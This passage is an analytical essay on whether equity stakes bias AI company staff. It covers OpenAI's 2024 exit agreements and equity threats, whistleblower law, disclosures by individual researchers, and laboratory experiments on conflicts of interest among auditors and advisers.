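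Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised publicly the next day. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

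On May 22 Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Altman's signature appeared three times on the 2023 Aestas agreement. He signed for the company that managed Aestas, which also signed for the employees and other members under a power of attorney. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the exit letter with the 60-day warning. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release.

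Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman knew about the cancellation clause. His signature proves that he approved the agreement, but he may not have read the clause, which was around page 50 of a dense legal text. Kwon's position is harder to defend because the letter he signed was short and stated the threat in one plain sentence. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his public statement.

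The dispute over Altman's honesty later reached federal court. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused Altman in a declaration of directly lying to employees about how much he knew about company practices and how involved he was in them. Markov made the declaration in support of a brief that former employees filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, so he was not a neutral witness.

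### What OpenAI withdrew in May 2024

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and released most former employees who had already agreed to it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the exceptions were people with mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Departing employees usually have to negotiate a mutual clause, so the exception probably applied mainly to senior people, who may also have known the most.

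No one appears to have produced evidence that OpenAI ever cancelled vested units, but the threat may still have had an effect. Vox reported that most departing employees gave in under pressure, and a company has no reason to punish people who sign.

After the message, OpenAI still had power over former employees' money, because they could not sell their units unless it let them take part in a tender offer. They also still had duties of confidentiality from their time at the company.

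### Access to share sales

OpenAI had already used access to tender offers as a threat. After one departing employee refused to sign the first release and consulted a lawyer, the company stopped warning that it could cancel his units and told him instead that, if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept his units but had no practical way to sell them. OpenAI could have carried out this threat and still truthfully claimed that it had never taken back vested equity.

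CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), published on June 11, reported that OpenAI had held three sales of employee equity, in mid-2021, in spring 2023 and between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two of the sales, each former employee could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million each. At those limits and a constant price, someone with $20 million of equity would have needed ten sales to cash out after leaving, but two while still employed.

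Former employees who had joined a competitor could not take part in OpenAI's official tender offer and had to sell directly to the company or to investors it had approved. OpenAI said that the law required it to share certain information with every seller in a tender offer, and that in earlier offers it had disclosed detailed financial data and unannounced deals with Microsoft. That is a plausible reason to keep competitors' staff out of the main sale, but it does not explain why former employees who had not joined a competitor had a lower limit.

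Former employees also worried about OpenAI's right to buy back their units at fair market value. Each time they received units, they had to file a US tax form listing the fair market value as $0, and some asked whether OpenAI could later buy the units back for nothing. That figure was the value on the day of the grant, when a claim on future profits may be worth little, and it did not have to set the price of a later buyback. OpenAI said it had never made anyone sell for $0.

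The company also told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. But employees selling at the same price could still face very different limits on their sales, and the word "eligible" did not specify who could be excluded. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball, but that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over such sales. OpenAI's threat was more unusual because it tied the right to sell to a contract that banned criticism.

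OpenAI changed its stock sale rules later that month. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former employees, including those who had joined competitors, would have the same sales limit.

| OpenAI's power over a former employee's vested units | Its position after the 2024 changes |
|---|---|
| Cancel units if the person did not sign a release within 60 days | Had never cancelled vested units and would not do so |
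| Recover equity if the person broke the ban on criticism | Released most former staff from the ban, except where it was mutual |
| Force a sale at fair market value | Would not enforce the provision and would revise the documents |
| Set lower sales limits for former staff and exclude those at competitors | Same limits for everyone |
| Put current staff first if people wanted to sell more than investors would buy | Kept |

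The new rules seem to have worked in practice. Fortune (2024) reported in December that OpenAI had loosened its rules for a new tender offer at $210 a share. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that former employees were among the planned sellers in the next large sale. Donations took longer to resolve. OpenAI had previously let current employees give some vested equity to charity, but its June 2024 document did not settle whether former employees could too. According to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025), the company reopened donations to current and former staff in November 2025, about 18 months after first telling workers to expect a donation round.

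OpenAI still decides when to hold a sale, and current employees still have priority if too many people want to sell. A former employee who thinks the company might hold a grudge therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with it until they have sold all their equity.

### Whether the contracts kept people quiet

The documents prove that OpenAI used equity to restrict what people could say after they left, but it is harder to know how much criticism this prevented. Former employees may also have kept quiet because they had a duty of confidentiality, wanted another job in the industry, or had no serious complaint.

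Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, criticized the company publicly despite the threat. He resigned in the same month and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He published this on the day of Piper's first report, before OpenAI had released anyone from the ban.

Less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the contracts, five of its former employees put their names to a public letter about AI risk. This is consistent with the contracts having suppressed a lot of criticism, but the scandal had also given the former employees a reason to speak and an audience, and one of the five, Kokotajlo, had never signed the contract.

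The case also gives no direct evidence about the judgment of safety staff who still worked at OpenAI. People who signed the exit agreements gave up the right to criticise the company because an explicit contract tied their silence to money, which is different from motivated reasoning. A tester who owns shares might misjudge a model without having signed such a contract, but the exit agreements cannot show whether that happens.

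The exit agreements may also have affected current employees once they learned, in May 2024, how OpenAI had treated people who left. Before then, few seem to have understood the exit terms until they resigned, so the ban itself probably had little effect on them. One employee who resigned in June wrote in a company-wide chat that he had been "shocked and angered" by the news. He asked Altman how people could trust him to develop powerful AI safely when the company had threatened its own departing staff.

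### The "right to warn" letter and Anthropic's agreements

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. For example, an employee who thinks a model could help someone build a biological weapon may not be able to point to any law the company has broken.

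Their first request responded directly to OpenAI's contracts. They asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit". This wording would cover excluding critics from a tender offer as well as cancelling their vested equity. Quartz reported that they also wanted an anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board and regulators. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

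According to TIME, eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. All the signatories still at OpenAI were anonymous. They may have feared for their jobs, their equity or their relations with colleagues, but the letter doesn't show which.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had decided that their routine use conflicted with its mission and had begun removing them in June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

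If McCandlish's account is right, a departing Anthropic employee who refused to sign would lose only severance pay and keep their vested equity. But he also said that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. As at OpenAI, this meant outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was satisfied or had promised to keep quiet.

### The SEC complaint and whistleblower law

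In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's agreements with staff. An SEC rule forbids obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible violation of securities law. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had made them give up the rewards that the government pays some whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and noted that it had already changed its exit papers.

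The 2024 release supports only part of this complaint. It expressly allowed employees to give information to state and federal agencies, but required them to give up any money they might receive for doing so. In September 2023, the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over a similar term in its separation agreements, which made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. Older OpenAI contracts may have been stricter than the 2024 release. It is unclear whether the SEC acted on the complaint, and the agency often keeps its investigations confidential.

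US labour law already limited such contracts. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer could not offer severance agreements that broadly banned criticism and required secrecy. However, the ruling does not protect most managers. It concerns workers' rights to act together over their conditions of employment, so it might not protect a researcher who warned the public about a dangerous model.

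California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models and took effect in January 2026, addresses safety warnings more directly. Developers may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against those who do. These employees are those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which should include many safety staff. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

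SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not give employees a general right to go to the press or the public. OpenAI's 2024 release already let departing employees talk to government agencies, so much of the new law might not have affected its ban on public criticism. The law's definition also refers to employees and does not clearly cover people who have left. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover former employees and stop companies from making workers sign away its protections. However, it too would mainly protect reports to the authorities and within the company.

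## What AI company staff have said and done about their own shares

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). At the time, investors were preparing to buy employees' equity in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some of the employees who signed have since explained why, including a safety researcher who did so under oath.

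### The letter and the share sale

The sale's prospects depended on whether Altman was likely to return. On Saturday The Information reported that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected the sale to fail or to go ahead at a lower price. That night it looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. The lead investor, Thrive Capital, kept preparing the offer on the assumption that he would return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. On Monday Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without him. After the board reinstated him late on Tuesday, The Information reported that the sale was back on track and that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. A $1 billion sale would average about $1.3 million per employee,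 although former staff and investors could also have been among the sellers.

Some employees admitted that money mattered. *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* (Sohail) summarises Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff. Base pay typically started at $300,000, and a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars and equity were at stake. Microsoft had only verbally promised to match people's pay, and another employee doubted that it would compensate them for lost OpenAI equity. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes an interviewee who called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff".

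These admissions are more believable than denials would be because they don't flatter the people who made them, but they come from a few unnamed employees out of 770.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of very advanced AI, gave a different reason when she testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury she had signed because she thought that without Altman, OpenAI would fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

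Few witnesses would tell a jury that they had signed for the money, and Campbell was describing a decision from two and a half years earlier. On the other hand, Musk's lawyers had called her, and part of their case was that OpenAI had enriched its insiders, so an admission that she signed for money would have helped them more than the answer she gave. The two motives are also hard to separate, because the collapse she feared would have wiped out her equity.

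Social pressure probably added many signatures. More than 500 people had signed by late Monday morning, so most of the remaining 200 or so were joining a large majority. Anyone who held out risked being one of a few known dissenters if Altman returned, and only 23 people never signed. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Shontell also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter, which would mean that investors with their own money at stake influenced what employees signed.

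Each new signature made it more likely that, if the board held firm, most employees would leave OpenAI and those who stayed would hold worthless equity. An employee who supported the board on Friday could therefore have had a good financial reason to sign by Monday evening.

No one has published signing rates by size of holding or by team. Because 97% of staff signed, such figures could show little about how signers differed from non-signers. Such a high rate suggests that equity was not the only motive, because the signers must have included recent recruits with little or no vested equity.

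Musk's lawyers also asked Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, about his finances, presumably to suggest that his stake made him a less reliable witness. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that he confirmed holding equity worth more than $10 million. Lopatto, writing live court notes for *The Verge*, instead reported that he had already sold more than $10 million worth of shares and still held millions of dollars' worth.

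### Joe Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic, to help write the guidelines for Claude's character. He wrote in a public post about the move that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also wrote that owning equity might make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company's business. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value.

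A reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity at all. The reader thought anyone with a job like this should first make sure that an unfavourable judgment would not cost them a huge sum.

Carlsmith agreed that equity created a real conflict of interest. He wrote that it could distort how he read the evidence or make him want something other than what was best for the world. He thought refusing it would largely solve both problems, though a person on a cash salary might also avoid making trouble. He decided to accept it for the time being because the amount was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, but he also listed his own security and freedom, help for his family and money for his own projects. He planned to keep thinking about it and said he might sell or give up the equity if his role or the wider situation changed.

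His account is unusually credible because he admitted to partly selfish reasons. It also shows that a person can believe AI may end humanity, understand the conflict of interest and still take the shares. His plan to reconsider is the weak point, because if his influence over safety decisions grows, the shares may by then be worth far more and could bias his judgment about whether he needs to give them up.

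An Anthropic employee replied that owning equity did not affect their own decisions much. They said they could not remember ever thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for measures that would cost it money. They said pledging half of the shares to charity had been an easy decision, and that someone really influenced by equity would have put more effort into reducing their taxes. They thought friends, colleagues, a secure and prestigious job and even living in San Francisco or Berkeley distorted people's views far more than equity did.

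Another commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical, but was still confident that equity explained only a tiny part of their own bias. Introspection can't settle this disagreement, because people often don't notice their own motivated reasoning.

The employee's record of arguing for costly measures is better evidence, at least that the employee is not deliberately keeping quiet. Comparing it with the record of colleagues who own much less stock would make it more useful. It could not show which dangers the employee had dismissed too early and so never raised.

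Critics also argued that if social pressure from friends and colleagues is a larger problem than equity, staff should both refuse equity and plan how to resist that pressure. Several commenters thought this mattered most for someone like Carlsmith, whose independence might one day be important to people outside the company.

There was also an argument for safety staff owning shares. An employee who asks colleagues to accept a costly delay may persuade them more easily by pointing out that they will lose money too. By the same logic, outsiders should give more weight to a shareholder's warning than to a shareholder's reassurance.

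### Holden Karnofsky's stake through marriage

Someone who refuses equity still has a financial stake if their family owns it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In 2024, when he was moving into AI policy research, a critic suggested that he might be among the ten people in the world who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it.

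Karnofsky replied that his wife did not currently plan to sell all of her equity. He said that it was her decision, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, even if she owned no shares. He also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he argued for would reduce her equity's value if it had any effect. He did not expect this to reassure everyone.

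Each founder's remaining holding would be worth about $4 billion at Anthropic's listing price, even after the founders give away the 80% they have pledged. Karnofsky's disclosure gives readers a reason to be cautious, but they can't use it to work out how far to discount any particular argument. His public support for a pause is some evidence of independence, but it would be stronger evidence if a pause had been likely, because a shareholder risks very little money by supporting a policy that probably won't happen.

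Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In an interview, speaking only for himself, he said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop development over a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve, such as stricter regulation or similar pauses at other companies, which he called an "inherently difficult political judgement". This is a reasonable way to decide, but it leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning, because a shareholder could sincerely conclude each time that a pause would achieve nothing.

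### Donation pledges

Anthropic adds its own money when employees donate their shares. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, an employee said that relatively early staff receive a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity, and later staff a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. The employee who had defended owning equity had made a legally binding pledge to donate half, the most the match covered, and expected to donate most of the rest. That employee had not yet had a chance to sell any shares.

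The match can greatly increase how much money depends on the share price. The table shows this for employees who each hold $10 million of stock and pledge the maximum, assuming that Anthropic's contribution also rises and falls with its share price.

| Employee | Kept | Going to charity, with the match | Employee's loss if shares fall 2% | Charities' loss if shares fall 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
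| No pledge | $10 million | None | $200,000 | None |
| Later employee | $7.5 million | $5 million | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Early employee | $5 million | $20 million | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The pledge halves the early employee's personal loss, from $200,000 to $100,000. But it also creates a conflict of interest over the charities' money. If the employee cares as much about that money as about their own, their total loss rises to $500,000.

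The Anthropic employee made a similar point, but to defend owning shares. Their argument was that many colleagues planned to give far larger sums to the same causes, so even without equity they would have had 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

A stake meant for charity is probably less dangerous in one respect, because an altruist also cares about the people a model might harm. But the danger could be harder to notice, because a donor can feel that protecting the share price is generous. Many Anthropic staff also regard preventing AI disasters as a good cause, so they may think the company's commercial success pays for safety work elsewhere.

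A pledge leaves staff exposed to the share price until someone sells the shares and puts the money into something else. According to the same discussion, many staff who sold shares in earlier rounds had probably used the proceeds to exercise more options, because this could let them donate much more later if the price kept rising. Doing so would have increased their conflict of interest, which they could have reduced by investing the proceeds elsewhere. Plans to donate more later may also help explain why staff kept so many shares in the 2026 tender offer.

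### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, brought the question to a much larger audience. Coxon, 27, was not safety staff; he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts, in which he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. Stanciuc reported that Coxon was leaving the industry.

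Coxon told Mills that he had left before his Anthropic equity vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up that equity makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, but not that his assessment of the danger is accurate.

He still held equity in OpenAI. That equity would probably lose value if his warning led governments to slow down every AI company, but it might gain value if the warning mainly damaged Anthropic, a competitor. He criticised both companies, so there is little reason to think he was trying to help OpenAI.

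Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected it might, because companies under pressure to race have to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. His resignation is therefore not evidence that shares, or anything else, had already corrupted a safety decision at Anthropic.

Coxon mostly cited rivalry to explain why his colleagues carried on. Stanciuc reports Coxon's view that researchers see the dangers clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. This sounds like motivated reasoning, but the motive he described was fear of losing to someone worse. Owning shares could strengthen the belief that a competitor would move faster, since that belief also justifies staying in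 a very well-paid job, but Coxon's account does not show that it does.

Mills pointed out that other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had done so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. They may have waited for the money, or they may have needed years to become worried or to give up on changing the company from within. If they were waiting for the money, resignations over safety should cluster just after vesting dates, but there are probably too few such resignations to test this reliably.

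### Warnings from staff who still owned shares

Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead who had said Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Chief executive Dario Amodei agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), though he also published a plan to keep building. In 2025, several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it was safe. Such a ban could have cost them a lot of money if they owned shares in their employers.

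These statements are good evidence against the idea that owning shares makes people deny AI risk in general. They are weaker evidence about safety decisions, because a general warning is unlikely to delay any particular model. By the cost formula used earlier, the expected cost of such a warning to the speaker is close to zero. Investors still paid more than the planned price range when Anthropic listed two months after the warnings of September 2026. A tester's report that next month's model is too dangerous to release is more likely to delay a model, so its expected cost to the tester is higher.

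Some critics say that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful. But Coxon wrote that the fears were "not a marketing stunt". He left just before receiving the company's stock, which supports his claim, because someone trying to promote the company would be unlikely to do that.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised more specifically that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) paired this promise with a warning from Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School. Tallarita said that if staff made safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to put pressure on the company. Making the promise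 required no immediate sacrifice from Amodei. It will be clearer whether Anthropic is keeping it if the company delays an important model and explains why, or if it releases one over its own testers' objections and someone reveals this.

### Anthropic's question about worthless stock

According to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic also reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had "said no, I would not be happy". The candidate wanted to do good while also building a business that lasts.

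Fore also reported that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for the company's interviews, so those who cannot guess the right answer may be able to learn it from a coach. Even a truthful answer shows only whether a person could accept losing the money once everyone agreed that the danger was real. Motivated reasoning would affect staff earlier, while they were still deciding whether there was a danger. The question also comes too late for the early employees, who own most of the staff's stock.

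### Why a survey could mislead

No public survey appears to have compared the risk estimates of safety staff at AI companies with those of similar researchers elsewhere. Such a survey would be useful, but its results could easily mislead people about how owning shares affects those estimates, because people choose where to work partly based on what they already believe.

Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers. Half think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30%, and the other half think it is 5%. If a company hires 50 of the more worried researchers and 100 of the others, its staff's average estimate is 13%, compared with 18% among the researchers it did not hire. Hiring alone produces this difference, but a reader might think that owning shares had changed the staff's minds.

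The error can also go the other way. Suppose the company hires 100 worried researchers and 50 of the others, as a company that recruits from the AI safety community might. If owning shares then lowers the worried staff's estimates from 30% to 25%, the average inside the company is 18%, compared with 17% outside. Company staff would look slightly more worried than outsiders in the survey, even though owning shares had made most of them more optimistic.

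If the most worried employees left, their absence would distort the results further. Employees might also answer more cautiously if their employer ran the survey.

A better study would survey the same people before they joined and again several years later. It could also compare employees who joined just before a large rise in the share price with those who joined just after it. The two groups would probably have started with similar views, but the earlier group would have gained much more money. If that group later became less worried about their company's models, the shares would be a likely cause.

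Carlsmith published detailed views on AI risk for years before joining Anthropic, which allows a small version of the before-and-after comparison. He has said he will try to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, but he did not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues'. If his estimate of the danger falls, it will be hard to tell whether his shares, his colleagues or something he learned about the models caused the change.

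## Laboratory experiments on judgment under a financial stake

In a laboratory, researchers can assign a financial stake at random and then compare judgments. This separates the effect of owning shares from the effect of who gets hired, which a survey of staff can't easily do. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with AI safety staff. The closest experiments used auditors, advisers and, most often, students. Most found bias, though money was not always the main cause.

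### Valuing a company for a buyer or a seller

The first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) involved 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors read five accounting problems that had no clear answer under US rules. Half read that the company in question had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

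With five reviewers, as in the earlier example, a small difference like this lowers from 31% to 18% the chance that all five would reject doubtful accounting.

The auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the cases were hypothetical, no one's pay depended on the answers, and the result barely reached statistical significance.

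The second experiment added financial incentives. Moore and his colleagues put 112 people, mostly in their twenties, into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same file about a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate of $14 million.

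The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some depended on the client for a further payment of up to $10. The type of pay did not significantly affect the private valuations. Even the agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring their client, gave valuations that did so.

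A third experiment paid every agent a flat $9 and varied how well they knew their clients. The private valuations again differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. A few minutes of friendly conversation made no clear difference. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but that could have been chance.

If working for an interested party causes most of the bias, paying testers only in cash would remove little of it. But the second experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The agents also had to take a side before they tried to be impartial. This makes their position much like that of someone who defends the company's safety record in public and also judges its next model, but different from that of a tester who only runs experiments.

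### Forecasts by people who gain from high or low prices

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) tested the effect of a financial stake when there was no client. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. In most sessions, students playing farmers earned £1 for each £1,000 the later price was above £4,000, and students playing bakers earned £1 for each £1,000 it was below £16,000. All students could also earn an accuracy bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session.

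A forecast could not change the price, so a farmer gained nothing by predicting a high one. The farmers' forecasts still averaged £452 higher than the bakers', about 4% of the possible range. At £1 per £1,000, a price change of that size was worth 45 pence to a student.

Mayraz assigned roles to whole sessions of 10 to 13 students, so anything else that differed between the 12 sessions could have contributed to the gap. His statistical tests did not account for this.

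He used the accuracy bonus to compare two theories of wishful thinking. In the first, people weigh the pleasure of expecting a good outcome against the cost of being wrong, much as in Bénabou's model of group denial. In the second, wanting something to be true distorts their estimate whatever the error costs. The predicted bias in one person's forecast is:

First theory: η / (1 − η) × κσ² / α

Second theory: ψ × κσ²

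Here κ is how much the person gains or loses when the price moves, σ² measures their uncertainty about the price, α is the size of the accuracy bonus, η is the weight they give to pleasant anticipation, and ψ is their general optimism.

Under the first theory, making the bonus for accuracy five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. The gap between farmers and bakers was £298 with the £1 bonus, £569 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. The apparent increase may be due to chance, but the data are inconsistent with the predicted fall.

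Uncertainty mattered more, with a gap of £635 on the charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 on the others. Halving the stake roughly halved the gap, but too few students took part in those sessions to rule out chance. The formulas also can't hold for very large stakes, because a bias that grew in step with the stake would soon push forecasts outside the possible range.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022) found a similar bias when people had something to fear. Participants earned money for correctly identifying patterns on a screen, but were less likely to recognise patterns that meant they might receive a mild electric shock. In the version published in 2024, the bias also appeared when a pattern could cost people money, but not when it could only bring them a gain. If that holds more widely, shares may bias people most once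 they think of the money as already theirs and fear losing it.

### Learning of the incentive before or after the evidence

In another set of experiments, pairs of students read the file of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each predicted what a judge would award, with a small reward for accuracy, and then the two tried to settle.

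*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the results. When students learned their roles before reading the case file, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Knowing their side beforehand seems to have changed how they interpreted the evidence.

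Mayraz points out that students preparing to argue one side may have read the arguments for that side more closely and remembered them better, which would explain the result without wishful thinking. The distinction matters little for a safety report, since a tester who overlooks half the evidence will be wrong in either case.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, tested how the order of information affects paid advisers, following earlier work with Gneezy and others. An adviser recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about them. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2. Product B's chance was equally likely to be 80% or 40%, and the adviser saw the result of one random draw from it. The adviser earned 15 cents for recommending a particular product.

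Suppose the commission was for recommending B and the draw from B paid nothing. There is then a 75% chance that B is the worse version, so B is worth $1.00 to the client on average, compared with $1.20 for A. An adviser who recommends B earns the 15-cent commission but leaves the client 20 cents worse off on average.

In cases with a conflict like this, 79% of advisers who learned of their commission before seeing the draw recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. The order made no significant difference when the commission and the evidence favoured the same product. Most advisers recommended the product that paid them in either order, so the order explains only part of their behaviour, and some of them must have known that they were giving poor advice.

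Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also let advisers choose whether to see their commission or the evidence first. Of 712 people who said they worked in finance or law, 45% chose to see their commission first. Among ordinary online participants, 41% still chose this when it cost them a third of the commission, while 30% of another group gave up the same share to see the evidence first. Some people seem willing to pay to keep their own interests from affecting their judgment, while others seem willing to pay to make a self-interested recommendation easier to excuse.

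Safety staff at an AI company don't have this choice, because they know they own shares long before they see a test result. The advisers who gave worse advice were in the same position.

### Auditors and directors with pay tied to the share price

Few experiments have tested incentives that resemble equity. *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009) describes one in which students played members of an audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts. Some received bonuses tied to current investors' wealth, some received bonuses tied to future investors' wealth, and some received neither.

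Students whose pay depended on current investors preferred reports that made the company look better than it was. Those whose pay depended on future investors, who gain by buying cheaply, preferred reports that were too pessimistic. Students whose pay depended on neither group were the most objective. An AI employee who is about to sell shares has the first kind of incentive. A recruit whose first share grant has not yet been priced has a weak form of the second, although few people would exaggerate a danger to get cheaper shares.

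US rules bar an outside auditor from owning stock in a company it audits but allow audit committee members to own some, and many people prefer that they do, so that their interests match the shareholders'. An AI company's safety staff do work similar to an auditor's, but like committee members, they receive company stock as part of their pay.

Evidence from working internal auditors, who check their own employer, is more reassuring. FM magazine's *Internal auditors’ job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* reports a survey by the accounting professor Venkataraman Iyer, who found no sign that profit-based pay made internal auditors less objective. Auditors with such pay were more willing to suggest writing down the value of inventory, which would reduce profits. But Iyer did not assign the pay at random, and companies that offer it may hire stricter auditors. An auditor answering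 a survey also loses nothing by recommending a write-down.

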